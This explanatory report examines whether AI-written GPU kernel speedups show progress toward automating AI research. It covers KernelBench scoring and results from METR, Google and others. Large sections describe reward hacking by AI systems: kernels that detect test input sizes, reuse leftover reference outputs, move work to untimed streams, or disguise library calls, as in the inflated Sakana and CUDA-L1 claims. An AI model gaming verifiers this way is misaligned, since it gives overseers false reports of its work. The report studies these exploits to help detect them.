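# Reported AI kernel speedups as evidence about progress in automating AI research

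## What a kernel speedup is and how it is measured

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs one operation, or several combined, on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most of the computing in modern AI. Training or using a language model means repeatedly running kernels, such as one that multiplies two matrices or one that rescales a row of numbers. Specialist engineers used to write nearly all kernels, but language models now write them too. Developers who use language models for this usually publish a speedup, which is the running time of some existing code (the baseline) divided by the running time of the new kernel. A speedup of 2× means the new kernel takes half as long as the baseline.

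Reported kernel speedups interest many people who don't write kernels, because AI research relies on them. Some readers argue that if AI systems can improve the code that trains AI systems, the automation of AI research has begun. Others answer that many of the most striking speedups come from programs that exploited flaws in the test, or that the genuine ones show skill at one narrow kind of programming.

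### What a kernel does, and what fusion gains

*Programming Model*, part of NVIDIA's guide to its CUDA programming system, defines a kernel as a function that runs on the GPU. Launching a kernel starts many threads, often millions, which all run the same code on different pieces of the data. For example, a kernel can add two lists of a million numbers by having each thread add one pair. The threads use a large global memory, which the whole chip shares, and small on-chip memories, which are much faster to access. Much of the work of writing kernels is minimizing how often they access global memory.

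Horace He (2022) calculates in *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles* that the A100, an NVIDIA chip, can load about 400 billion numbers from global memory in one second and perform about 20 trillion operations in the same time. Because the chip must also write the results back, a kernel spends more time moving data than computing unless it does about a hundred operations on each number. Simple steps such as doubling every entry do far fewer.

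Fusion reduces this memory traffic by joining several operations in one kernel. Suppose a program takes the cosine of every number in a list, then the cosine of every result. Run as two kernels, this needs four passes through global memory, two to read and two to write. A fused kernel reads each number once, takes both cosines on the chip and writes the answer once. It needs only two passes, so it runs about twice as fast. Fusion helps large matrix multiplications much less, because their speed is usually limited by arithmetic.

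Faster kernels save money because AI companies pay for chips and electricity by the hour. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, roughly estimates in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) that optimised kernels save hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more worldwide. A company can also use the computing time saved to train a larger model on the chips it already has.

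Kernels also affect whether new research ideas are judged fairly. A new model design may look slow only because nobody has written good kernels for it yet, and those can take years to appear. FlashAttention, the kernel that made the attention step of today's language models fast, appeared in 2022, five years after the transformer design those models use.

### A KernelBench task from start to finish

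Much of the evidence about AI-written kernels comes from *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) or benchmarks derived from it. *KernelBench* gives language models 250 tasks. Each task starts from working code in PyTorch, the software library in which researchers write most AI models, and the language model has to replace it with faster code that gives the same answers.

The worked example is a matrix multiplication. The PyTorch reference is a short file with a class named Model, which multiplies A by B in a single line. The file also sets the sizes (A has 256 rows and 131,072 columns, and B has the reverse) and contains a function that fills both with random numbers. The language model is given this file, brief instructions and one solved example that adds two lists. It must return a class named ModelNew. It may use any technique and any GPU programming language, and it may leave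 parts of the original unchanged. In the sample answer, each thread computes one of the 65,536 entries of the result by looping through 131,072 multiplications. This simple method doesn't use the chip's shared memory.

An automatic test, called the verifier, then checks the kernel's output and times it. It runs the old and new code on five sets of random inputs, always of the same sizes. The two outputs need not match exactly, because computers round decimal numbers and a different order of operations gives slightly different rounding. *KernelBench*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab blog post that presented the benchmark, allows an error of 0.01 plus 1% of the value's size, so an entry that should be 5 may be off by about 0.06. The lab describes this tolerance as deliberately generous, to allow for lower-precision arithmetic and different algorithms.

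To check whether five inputs are enough, Ouyang and colleagues tested 100 generated kernels on 100 inputs as well. Fifty kernels were correct on all inputs in both tests. The other fifty crashed, failed to compile, or gave wrong output every time. Five inputs therefore caught ordinary mistakes as well as 100 did. But the extra inputs were of the same kind, so a kernel that is wrong only on other kinds of input would have passed both tests.

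The tolerance can also let incorrect kernels pass. In one task the kernel must compute a softmax, which turns each row of numbers into fractions that add up to 1. Each row has 393,216 entries, so a typical correct entry is around 0.0000025. This is so far below the tolerance that a kernel that returns only zeros passes. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) found that all zeros would pass on 4 of the 60 single-operation tasks it examined at 16-bit precision.

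The verifier runs each version three times to warm up the chip, then times 100 more runs and takes the mean. Repeated runs varied little, with a standard deviation under 3% of the mean. If the reference averages 2 milliseconds and the new kernel averages 1 millisecond, the speedup is 2×.

The 250 tasks come in three levels:

- Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication or a convolution (the basic step of many image models). PyTorch already calls expert-written kernels for these, so there may be little left to gain.
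- Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, for instance a convolution followed by two simpler steps. This is where fusion pays.
- Level 3 has 50 complete model designs, among them AlexNet, an early image classifier, and MiniGPT, a small language model.

The original evaluation left out a fourth level of 20 larger tasks. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* later repaired weak tasks and changed many problem sizes, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

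### The score, and the first results

The benchmark's own score has the name fast_p. It is the share of all tasks on which the kernel is correct and its speedup is greater than p:

fast_p = (tasks with a correct kernel and a speedup above p) ÷ (all tasks)

Say a model attempts 100 tasks and writes a correct kernel for 60. Of those 60 kernels, 20 are faster than the baseline, including 5 that are more than twice as fast. Then fast_0 is 60%, fast_1 is 20% and fast_2 is 5%. An incorrect kernel counts as a failure however fast it runs. The original paper concentrated on fast_1, and later evaluations commonly report fast_1 and fast_2, according to *D2K-Bench* (2026), a newer kernel benchmark.

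The scores were low in February 2025. The table gives fast_1 for one attempt per task, first against PyTorch's default "eager" mode, which runs operations one at a time, and then against torch.compile, a PyTorch tool that fuses some operations automatically.

| Model | Level 1 (eager / compile) | Level 2 (eager / compile) | Level 3 (eager / compile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% / 18% | 5% / 4% | 0% / 4% |
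| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% / 29% | 7% / 2% | 2% / 2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 10% / 28% | 24% / 19% | 12% / 4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 12% / 38% | 36% / 37% | 2% / 2% |

Most failures were code that didn't compile, crashed, or gave the wrong answer. The median correct kernel on Levels 1 and 3 was slower than PyTorch. But the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab describes a kernel by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that fused a matrix multiplication, a division, a sum and a scaling, for a speedup of about 3×. On another task, several models replaced multiplication by a diagonal matrix (one that is zero everywhere off the diagonal) with an equivalent rescaling of rows, for a speedup of more than 12×. Ten rounds of feedback, with error messages and timing data, raised DeepSeek R1's score on Level 2 from 36% to 72%.

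In the Level 1 column, the same DeepSeek R1 kernels beat the baseline on 12% of tasks when PyTorch ran in its ordinary mode and on 38% when it ran with a tool meant to make it faster. The tool adds a small fixed delay, which outweighs the gain on very short tasks. Because a speedup is the ratio of the baseline's time to the kernel's, a slower baseline raises it even when the kernel hasn't changed.

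*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 five attempts per task and used a stricter output check and a faster PyTorch baseline. The model still beat that baseline on 52% of Level 1 tasks, 65% of Level 2 and 32% of Level 3.

### Why the choice of average matters

A benchmark produces one speedup per task, and these must be reduced to a single number for a headline. Suppose the new kernel runs exactly as fast as the baseline (1×) on nine of ten tasks, and scores 100× on the tenth by exploiting a flaw in the verifier.

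| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.9× |
| Geometric mean | about 1.58× |
| Median | 1× |
| Share of tasks faster than the baseline (fast_1) | 10% |

Each line correctly summarizes the same ten results, but none of the ten kernels does its job any faster than before. "An average speedup of 10.9×" would be arithmetically correct but provide no useful information.

The geometric mean multiplies the n speedups together and takes the nth root. It is the usual choice for ratios because a kernel at 2× and another at 0.5× average to 1×, while their arithmetic mean is 1.25×, a gain that isn't there. It also reduces the effect of a single absurd result, but in the example, one cheat in ten tasks still produces an apparent improvement of 58%. The cheat doesn't change the median, but neither would four legitimate kernels at 3× if the other six stayed at 1×. fast_1 counts the cheat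 as one success, the same as a legitimate kernel that is 5% faster.

Two evaluations can both report a geometric mean speedup but calculate it differently. METR took the best of many attempts on each task and counted the task as 1× if every attempt was slower than the original code. This is sensible, because a user would keep the original, but it means the average can never fall below 1×. Zhang and colleagues averaged only correct kernels and included slowdowns at their measured values. If the kernel for one task runs at 2× the original speed and the kernel for another runs at 0.5×, the mean is about 1.41× under METR's rule and 1× under Zhang and colleagues' rule.

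In the *KernelBench-Verified* tests, GPT-5.5's kernels beat the baseline on 65% of Level 2 tasks, but their geometric mean was 0.85×, slower than PyTorch, because the slowdowns were larger than the speedups. The 65% is relevant to someone who can choose the faster version for each task, and the 0.85× to someone who has to use the whole set.

### Three questions about a reported speedup

The cheat in the ten-task example is an exploit, a way of scoring well on the verifier without doing the intended work faster. Researchers also call this reward hacking. GPT-5.5 did it on a task called ReLU, which replaces every negative number in a list with zero. The test inputs contained no negative numbers, so the correct output was the same as the input. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's kernel checked whether the input had the size used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. The verifier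 recorded a correct answer and a speedup of 374×. Published headline results have also included exploits, most famously those of the Japanese company Sakana AI in 2025. So the first question about a reported speedup is whether the number is correct.

A correctly measured speedup may still not hold in real use. The benchmark *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs kernels inside working AI software because scores for isolated kernels often track the measures that matter in deployment but are not equivalent to them. One reason is that a single kernel may account for very little of the total running time. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a 1.235× speedup on an operation that takes up 3% of the running time, which saves about 0.6% of the total. They also measured the share of running time that seven real workloads spent on operations where a generated kernel had a realistic chance of helping.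 It ranged from 8.9% for a large language model answering questions to 58.2% for a system that recommends products or posts.

When judging the pace of AI research, it helps to treat KernelBench as a rule-out test, where failure shows that a capability is absent but success does not show that it is present. A model that can't beat plain PyTorch code on small tasks is not about to replace a laboratory's kernel engineers, but a model that can may not be either. METR read its own results this way. Its agents reached an average speedup of about 2×, counting the best kernel from any model on each task, but METR warned that this did not directly imply that models could automate the work of human experts.

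The quantity that matters for the pace of research is the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI capabilities advance with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 2, a year's progress takes six months. The term comes from the *Takeoff Forecast*, part of AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. The *Takeoff Forecast* assigns a multiplier of 250 to an AI vastly better at AI research than the best human.

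In separate work on forecasting, METR (2025) measures progress in "effective compute", which is how many times more computing power a team would have needed to match the newer model with the older model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt. METR's threshold for a dramatic acceleration is a two-year period in which a year's worth of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, happens every four months. That is three times the old pace, whatever the cause, whereas the progress multiplier measures only the part due to AI help.

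A 2× kernel speedup means that one operation takes half as long on one kind of chip, whereas a 2× progress multiplier means that research moves twice as fast. To achieve that, AI would have to speed up whatever limits researchers, which may be computing time, but may also be a shortage of good ideas or the weeks it takes to run an experiment and interpret the result.

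## The case that speedups show AI research being automated

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues for this view in *Import AI 455*, a newsletter issue from May (Clark, 2026). He estimates at least a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved, and he cites progress in kernel design as part of the evidence.

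If models can write kernels in place of specialists, part of AI development no longer needs people. An AI company can then use the computing time that faster kernels save to build the next model, which may write even better kernels. People in the field call this loop recursive self-improvement.

A speedup can support this view in two ways. The faster kernel may help cause the automation by freeing computing time for research. The speedup may also be a sign of automation, because a model that writes good kernels can probably do other engineering work in an AI laboratory. Clark (2026) relies mainly on the second argument in *Import AI 464*, which calls kernel benchmarks a "meaningful signal" of how well AI systems can build themselves, since kernel design resembles the other tasks that AI development requires.

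The strength of that inference depends on what AI research mostly involves. Clark thinks it is mostly engineering, in which researchers take a system that works, make it bigger, see what breaks and fix it. Ideas on the scale of the transformer are rare, so AI could automate most of the work without coming up with any. The same speedup is much weaker evidence for someone who thinks the hard part is deciding what to try.

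### Scarce work with a measurable result

Many of the people who say kernel experts are scarce have something to sell. A speaker presenting a vendor's product at AI Engineer's 2025 conference said these experts already have more work than they can cover. The work keeps growing because each new chip may need its own version of a kernel. PyTorch developers, who build a kernel-writing agent themselves, say teams lack the time to tune kernels by hand. In an application for $15,000 on the funding site Manifund, the maintainer of the benchmark site kernelbench.com calls kernel engineering one of the actual bottlenecks in AI research. But METR, which has no such product, also notes that human kernel engineers often earn thousands of dollars per kernel, which companies don't usually pay for work that is easy to get done.

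Kernels also suit AI agents because a computer can check the result. An agent can write a kernel, learn within minutes whether it is correct and how fast it runs, and try again hundreds of times without human supervision. Clark notes as a caveat that this makes kernel design unusually easy to automate. It helps explain why progress has been fast, but is also a reason to expect slower progress on research tasks that lack such a test.

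Clark found no kernel benchmark popular enough to show a trend over several years, and so turned to a related task that Anthropic gives to each new Claude model. The model must speed up a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor. Anthropic measures the average speedup over the unmodified starting code:

| Model | Date | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.9× |
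| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 52× |

The models' speedups on this task are about the cleanest trend available, because the task stayed the same while the models changed. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a 4× speedup, but that figure is less helpful than it looks because it doesn't show what speedup an expert would reach after a week.

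### METR's measurements

METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, predates the current wave of kernel results. It tested whether agents could automate a day's work in machine learning engineering, and compared them with human experts on the same tasks. One task was to write a faster kernel, and an agent's kernel beat those of all the experts who tried. The agents did less well on the benchmark as a whole. *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with METR's Neev Parikh, reports that their results improved a great deal when METR took the best of several runs, but still fell short of the top experts'. So even in 2024, AI was better at writing kernels than at machine learning engineering in general.

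METR's kernel study of February 2025 was the first serious attempt to measure how much a well-funded agent could achieve. It used Stanford's KernelBench tasks but removed 45 of the 250. Some of the removed tasks had outputs too close to zero to check reliably. In others, the output hardly depended on the input, so an agent could have stored the answer instead of computing it. METR then added 14 harder tasks based on models that were current in 2024, including the language model DeepSeek-V3 and a video generator.

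The agent worked on eight attempts at a time. Whenever one finished, the agent started another from either the original code or an earlier attempt chosen based on its speed. Most models got 300 attempts per problem, but OpenAI's o1, which cost more, got 40. METR threw out 17 solutions that used a feature its timer couldn't measure properly, and one that was unrealistically fast.

In the original KernelBench runs, the best kernel from any of seven models gave an average speedup of only 1.05× on these tasks. METR's agent reached 1.81× with just three of those models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1). The newer o3-mini reached 1.81× by itself, and the best kernel from any model gave 2.01×. METR timed all of these kernels against plain PyTorch code.

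The speedup rose from 1.05× to 1.81× without a new model. METR attributes the increase mainly to the agent program and better prompts, but METR also spent up to $35 per problem, compared with about $1 in the original runs. The whole project took about four engineer-weeks. People who think automation is under way can cite the increase as a reason to treat early benchmark scores as underestimates, since a low score may only mean that nobody tried very hard to raise it.

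METR also calculated how long a job must be for the agent to pay for itself. With o3-mini, the average break-even point was 27 hours of computing on an H100, an NVIDIA data centre chip. At a speedup of 1.81×, a 27-hour job takes about 15 hours, and the 12 hours of saved chip time roughly cover the cost of the search. A job would have to be far longer to recover a human engineer's fee. A small research group that would never hire a kernel engineer can therefore afford an AI-written kernel, so agents can add to the supply of kernels even where they are worse than the experts.

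METR had several reasons for its warning that these results don't show AI automating the experts' work:

- The starting code was naive PyTorch, which is typical of small research groups but not of large companies.
- Every task ran on one GPU, while the largest models need many GPUs that exchange data.
- The tasks covered running models but not training them.
- No human attempted the same tasks.
- Frontier labs probably spend about five engineer-years on making each model architecture run fast. By METR's estimate that is about 100,000 times what its agents spent.

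The kernels were also less sophisticated than the best human ones. METR's agents failed to adapt FlashAttention 2, a later version of the expert-written attention kernel, to new constraints. Employees of frontier labs told METR privately that the work was not close to improving on what the labs already had.

### Stronger baselines

Some of these objections have weakened now that developers have timed AI-written kernels against much better code than plain PyTorch. PyTorch's team tested its KernelAgent on KernelBench's 100 single-operation tasks against PyTorch code compiled with torch.compile. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, ran a group of agents for three weeks on 235 problems from NVIDIA's SOL-ExecBench, which are drawn from real models. *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation*, by Li, Khudia and Jin at the software company Databricks, compares their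 system's kernels with the best ones in vLLM, open-source software that many companies use to run language models. Claude Fable 5 ranked first on KernelBench-Mega, a kernelbench.com benchmark separate from Stanford's KernelBench.

| Who wrote the kernels | Speedup | Baseline | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's KernelAgent | 1.56× on average | torch.compile, default settings | Its developers |
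| Cursor's agents | 1.38× (geometric mean) | Existing software for each problem | Cursor, with NVIDIA's test |
| Databricks' agents (Li and colleagues) | 1.8× to 5.2× | Best kernels in vLLM | Databricks |
| Claude Fable 5 (Clark) | 18.71× | Optimised PyTorch | kernelbench.com |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the tasks and chips differ. Three of the four developers measured their own product. But METR's complaint about naive baselines doesn't apply to any of these results, and all the speedups are well above 1×.

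The Fable result differs from the others in its size and in the kind of work it involved. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the computer normally launches a series of kernels. Every launch takes time, and data may have to go back through the slow global memory between launches. Fable wrote a megakernel, which does all the work for a token in one launch, while the other high-scoring entries used between 4 and 14. Fable reached 18.71×, compared with 14.4× for Claude Opus 4.8, 11.14× for the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and 4.34× for GPT-5.5 on the same task. Clark helped found the company that makes Fable, but the benchmark's maintainer is independent of the labs, publishes a full record of every run, and reports disqualifying several impressive results for cheating. However, Fable achieved its speedup on an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation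 chip, and large labs mostly train their models on data centre chips.

The Databricks kernels bear on a different part of the argument, because here agents do work that would otherwise not get done. A general-purpose library has to handle inputs of any size, which makes it somewhat slower. Li and colleagues had agents write separate kernels for the particular sizes that occur when Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model, is running. In the one case they describe step by step, the best kernel cut the time from 0.025 to 0.018 milliseconds, and the largest gain for any one input size was 1.6×. That is below the 1.8× to 5.2× range, so the headline figures must come from other kernels. Hardly anyone would pay an expert thousands of dollars to write a kernel for a single input size, but an agent makes this affordable.

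Some AI-written kernels are also in commercial use. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system of the same name that Meta uses to optimise the models that choose what its users see. The system writes kernels for NVIDIA and AMD chips and for Meta's own. Public code for Meta's chips is scarce, so the language model can't have learned to program them from its training data, and the system supplies the missing documentation. It also produced correct code for all 250 KernelBench tasks, though this result doesn't measure speed.

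### Google's MaxKernel and the human experts

The most direct comparison with human experts comes from Google. *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that write kernels for TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The agents use Gemini 3.1 Pro to plan a kernel, write it, test it, tune its settings and study a record of where the kernel spent its time, then start again. In the best-performing version, five agents work separately for five rounds each and the system keeps the fastest correct kernel. The feedback matters a great deal. The agents produced a correct kernel on all 50 tasks, while the same model did so on only 10 when it was simply asked for 100 kernels per task.

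Experts had already written kernels by hand for eight of those tasks. *JAXBench* (2026), the benchmark the tasks come from, includes these kernels as upper bounds on what one might expect from an AI. Wang and colleagues report that MaxKernel achieved a geometric mean speedup of 2.32× on the eight tasks.

The agents' 2.32× speedup was measured against ordinary code that Google's standard compiler had optimised. The experts' kernels reached 2.02× over the same baseline, so the agents' kernels were about 15% faster (2.32 ÷ 2.02 ≈ 1.15). The paper's detailed results give different averages, 2.69× for the agents and 2.43× for the experts, which makes the lead about 11%. The news article *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x* (Voss, 2026) misreported the 2.32× as a speedup over human-written kernels, which would mean that the agents had more than halved the experts' running times.

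Even that lead is fragile, because eight kernels are too few to show whether the agents or the experts are better. The agents won on four kernels, lost on three and tied on one. On paged attention, which handles the memory of a running language model, the agents reached a 6.74× speedup and the experts 2.41×. Without that kernel, the experts would lead by 2.43× to 2.36×. The experts won by 4.65× to 1.42× on a variant called ragged paged attention, and without that kernel the agents would lead by 2.95× to 2.21×.

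But a company can use whichever kernel is faster for each task, the agents' or the experts'. If Google did this for all eight tasks, the geometric mean speedup would be about 3.17×, roughly 30% better than the experts alone. This is a stronger argument for the view than the headline average, because it measures what the agents add to a team that already has good engineers.

The comparison may have favoured the agents somewhat. The experts' kernels come from a general library and may not have been tuned for the exact input sizes in the test, while the agents worked only on those sizes. Google also ran the test on its own system. But Wang and colleagues kept hand-tuned kernels out of the documents the agents could look up, and they fixed the correctness tests before the agents began so the agents couldn't change them.

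These results weaken some of METR's reasons for doubt. There is now a comparison with human experts, and the agents are competitive. METR's agents could not adapt FlashAttention 2 in early 2025, but MaxKernel reached 2.37× on the TPU version of that task, close to the experts' 2.47×. MaxKernel also cut one training step for a component of the Qwen3-Next model from 84.51 to 17.99 milliseconds, although the baseline there was standard code without expert tuning. The objection about work spread over many chips still applies to nearly all of these results. In 2026, the maintainer of kernelbench.com was still seeking money to test models on kernels that pass data between eight GPUs.

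### How much people still do

A fast kernel is evidence of automation only if the AI did the work, and in many of these projects engineers designed the search and chose what to optimise. A contest at MLSys 2026, a machine learning systems conference, allows a rough comparison. SyFI (2026), a University of Washington group, entered one system in which people set the strategy and agents wrote the code, and another in which agents did both. On a kernel for Gated DeltaNet, a newer alternative to standard attention, the fully automatic entry came first and the one with human direction came second. The organisers judged the entries, so this is better evidence than a company's own test. However, the result covers only one kernel, and the rivals were other teams' agents rather than experts writing by hand.

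At Databricks, agents took over writing kernels, while engineers still decided which results to believe. Li and colleagues expected the search for fast kernels to be the hard part, but writing new versions took little effort, and the system could only move as fast as they could check the results. They spent their early design work on the checker instead of on the instructions to the model.

Databricks also made one of the boldest statements of this view. In July 2026 the company claimed the top place on a kernel leaderboard, and an engineer there called the result a "sneak peek at recursive self-improvement". Databricks did not hold the lead for long. Dumoulin (2026), in *CompoundingKernel*, reports holding first place on SOL-ExecBench's L1 board since 27 October, apart from one brief loss. A high rank shows that agents can beat other entries, but recursive self-improvement would require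 the faster kernels to help build the next version of the model that wrote them. The Databricks kernels that Li and colleagues describe make an existing model cheaper to run.

Google comes closer, because its agents use Gemini to write kernels for the family of chips it trains Gemini on. An earlier Google DeepMind system, AlphaEvolve, has already sped up a kernel used to train Gemini.

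## The case that many speedups come from exploited tests

The speedups cited in the case for automation are evidence only if the kernels did the work that developers timed. Developers usually rely on a verifier to check this, and sceptics distrust it. Search programs and training methods both favour whatever scores well, so they are likely to exploit any flaw in the verifier eventually. In 2025 two companies, Sakana AI and DeepReinforce, published very large speedups that came largely from such flaws.

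### Why the largest speedups are the least reliable

A search program keeps the fastest kernel that the verifier accepts, and often bases its next attempts on that kernel. If one attempt in several hundred skips the required computation and still passes, it will be the fastest by far, so the program will keep it. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which analyses thousands of runs by agents using three frontier models, treats such reward hacking as a central way for self-improving systems to fail.

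Reinforcement learning can train a model to exploit tests habitually. The model writes many kernels, a verifier scores them, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring kernels more likely. If the model can rarely write a kernel that is both correct and fast, exploits may be the only attempts that score well, and the training then mostly teaches exploits. *Kevin* (2025), which describes a model trained on 180 KernelBench tasks, reports that reward hacking was prevalent. For example, the model could copy the PyTorch reference code instead of writing a kernel, so the developers added strict rules to stop it.

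Legitimate speedups are also limited, for example to about 2× for the fused cosine kernel described earlier. A kernel that skips the work can exceed that limit because its measured time can be close to zero.

Suppose a verifier accepts 1,000 kernels, and 20 of them are exploits that score 50× or more. Of the other 980, which are legitimate, 98 are more than twice as fast as the baseline, and only 2 of those reach 50×. Exploits would then make up 17% of the kernels scoring above 2× and 91% of those scoring 50× or more.

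| Kernels | Total | Exploits | Share that are exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Above 2× | 118 | 20 | 17% |
| 50× or more | 22 | 20 | 91% |

Even if a verifier is right about 98% of the kernels it accepts, it can be wrong about nearly all of the ones that get publicity.

### How exploits raise the score

Some kernels pass the output check without computing the answer. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab describes kernels that do nothing. The verifier first runs the PyTorch reference, which leaves the correct answer in memory. If the verifier then reads the new kernel's output from that same region, it gets the right numbers and records a very short running time.

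Other kernels can compute an answer once, while the verifier checks the output, and then return a stored copy during the timed runs, so the measured time covers little more than a look-up. One variant identified an input by its location in memory, so when new numbers arrived at the same location, it returned the old answer, which was wrong but occasionally close enough to pass.

A loose tolerance can have the same effect. Agarwal and colleagues showed that a kernel returning only zeros would pass on some tasks, and they found two generated kernels that exploited this instead of doing the work. An automatic cheating detector missed both because it checks for calls to ready-made libraries, and these kernels made none.

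A second group of exploits produces correct answers but makes the kernel look faster than it is. A GPU can work through several queues of instructions, called streams, at once, and KernelBench's original timer measured only the main one. A kernel that moved its work to another stream seemed to finish almost immediately, while the work continued after the timer had stopped. In another exploit, lazy evaluation, the kernel returns a placeholder instead of an answer, and the computation runs only when the verifier checks the placeholder, after the timing has ended.

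An AI system can also change the task. The crudest way is to shrink the problem, for instance by processing fewer examples at once than the task specifies. Halving the number of examples roughly halves the running time, which looks like a 2× speedup even though each example takes as long as before.

Lower precision is less clearly an exploit. Storing each number in 16 bits instead of 32 halves the data the kernel has to move, so a kernel limited by memory traffic can run up to twice as fast. KernelBench's original tolerance was deliberately set loose enough to allow this, whereas NVIDIA's *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) classifies it as an exploit and reports that it was the most common one. A user who can accept less exact answers could also run the PyTorch code at lower precision, so the fair baseline would be PyTorch at the same precision as the kernel.

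Some code passes as a new kernel but leaves the computation to an existing library. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six types of hack. In the simplest, the model's code calls the PyTorch operation it should have replaced. In others, the model adds a kernel that copies the finished result, or one that adds zeros and multiplies by ones, so the code appears to contain custom work. *TritonRL* (2025) points out that syntax checks don't catch the subtler ways of handing off the computation.

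A submission that calls the baseline has a speedup of about 1×, but it still raises both the success rate and the average speedup, because an honest attempt at the same task might have failed or run at 0.3×. If the model also switches on a faster PyTorch setting that the baseline didn't use, the code does run faster, but PyTorch's engineers deserve the credit.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In *The AI CUDA Engineer* (20 February 2025), Lange, Prasad and colleagues presented what they called the first comprehensive system for discovering and optimising kernels fully automatically. The system used language models to translate PyTorch code into CUDA, then improved the result by a kind of evolution, in which the models wrote new variants based on the best earlier ones. Sakana claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than plain PyTorch. METR's average speedup, from the same month,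 was about 2×.

Sakana also released its roughly 30,000 kernels, and outsiders began to test them. One kernel that Sakana listed with a speedup of about 150× turned out to be 3× slower than the baseline, so the published number was about 450 times too high.

Sakana admitted the problem in a statement printed in Hackster's article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, saying that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had avoided the correctness check in a number of cases. That description fits the trick with leftover answers. The system had also found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised to its readers, tightened its tests and promised a revised paper. Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2025), reported that some of the kernels were bogus but called some of the results impressive and presented the work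 as an example of AI optimising AI.

The revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reports much smaller speedups. A new version of the system achieved an average speedup of 3.13× on KernelBench's 200 Level 1 and Level 2 tasks, or 1.49× when the researchers excluded tasks they considered contaminated. Kernels on contaminated tasks had reached fake speedups of 50× to 120×.

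They also built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which varies the inputs and their sizes. The best kernels on this benchmark were up to 2.5× faster than PyTorch at the forward pass, in which a model computes its output. Gains were smaller on the backward pass, which training also requires. Some of the kernels for simple operations performed worse on input sizes that the search hadn't used.

The revised system that produced the 1.49× figure used newer models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody reran the old experiment with a sound verifier. The 1.49× figure is therefore not a corrected value of the original 10–100× claim.

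The fall from 3.13× to 1.49× also only partly reflects cheating. Lange, Sun and colleagues excluded 88 of the 200 tasks, 62 of them only because Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the PyTorch baseline to be inefficient or to contain redundant steps. One of those 62 is the diagonal matrix task from KernelBench's first results. Sakana's kernel uses the same shortcut as the models did there and gives the right answer for any input, so its 51× speedup is real, though the baseline is code that a careful programmer wouldn't have written.

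Another excluded task applies softmax to a single number, which always gives 1. A kernel with that constant hard-coded scored a 124× speedup. Its output is also correct for every input, so no output check would reject it, and the benchmark's designers have to fix the task itself.

Researchers still use the archive, but with precautions. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its own kernels with Sakana's on 59 problems. For each problem, it uses the fastest Sakana kernel that neither exploits the test nor merely calls PyTorch.

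*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined 229 of Sakana's original kernels for wrong answers, forbidden library calls and timing tricks. Of these, 94 passed, 120 failed and 15 were undecided. Only 35 gave wrong output, while 93 broke the rule on library calls. The auditors added that rule themselves, as the original instructions did not ban library calls outright. The 120 failures are therefore a poor estimate of how many kernels cheated, but 35 wrong answers out of 229 is a bad result whether or not library calls are allowed.

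### CUDA-L1

Five months after Sakana's announcement, DeepReinforce released CUDA-L1, a version of the DeepSeek-V3 language model that it had trained by reinforcement learning with speed as the reward. The first version of the paper, *CUDA-L1* (Li, Sun et al., 2025), reported an average speedup of 17.7× over all 250 KernelBench tasks, with a peak of 449×.

DeepReinforce found that 82 of its 250 generated kernels (32.8%) moved work to streams that the timer didn't follow. This loophole alone had produced an overall speedup of about 18×, which the company's write-up, *CUDA-L1* (2025), calls "entirely fake".

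DeepReinforce's paper describes checking each kernel on 1,000 random inputs, where KernelBench uses five, timing each candidate for 30 minutes on a GPU that ran nothing else, and repeating any result above 3× on a second GPU. These are good precautions against noise and honest mistakes. But they don't catch a kernel whose work the timer misses, because it gives the right answer on all 1,000 inputs and appears just as fast on the second GPU.

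The repair was to make the timer wait for every stream. The table compares the first and revised versions of the results on the A100 chip:

| CUDA-L1 result | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, all tasks | 17.7× | 3.12× |
| Highest speedup | 449× | 120× |
| Mean, Level 3 | 50.8× | 2.96× |
| Median, Level 3 | 2.66× | 1.94× |

On Level 3, the mean speedup fell to about a seventeenth of its old value, while the median fell by about a quarter. This is consistent with the sceptics' argument that the false speedups were concentrated among the largest.

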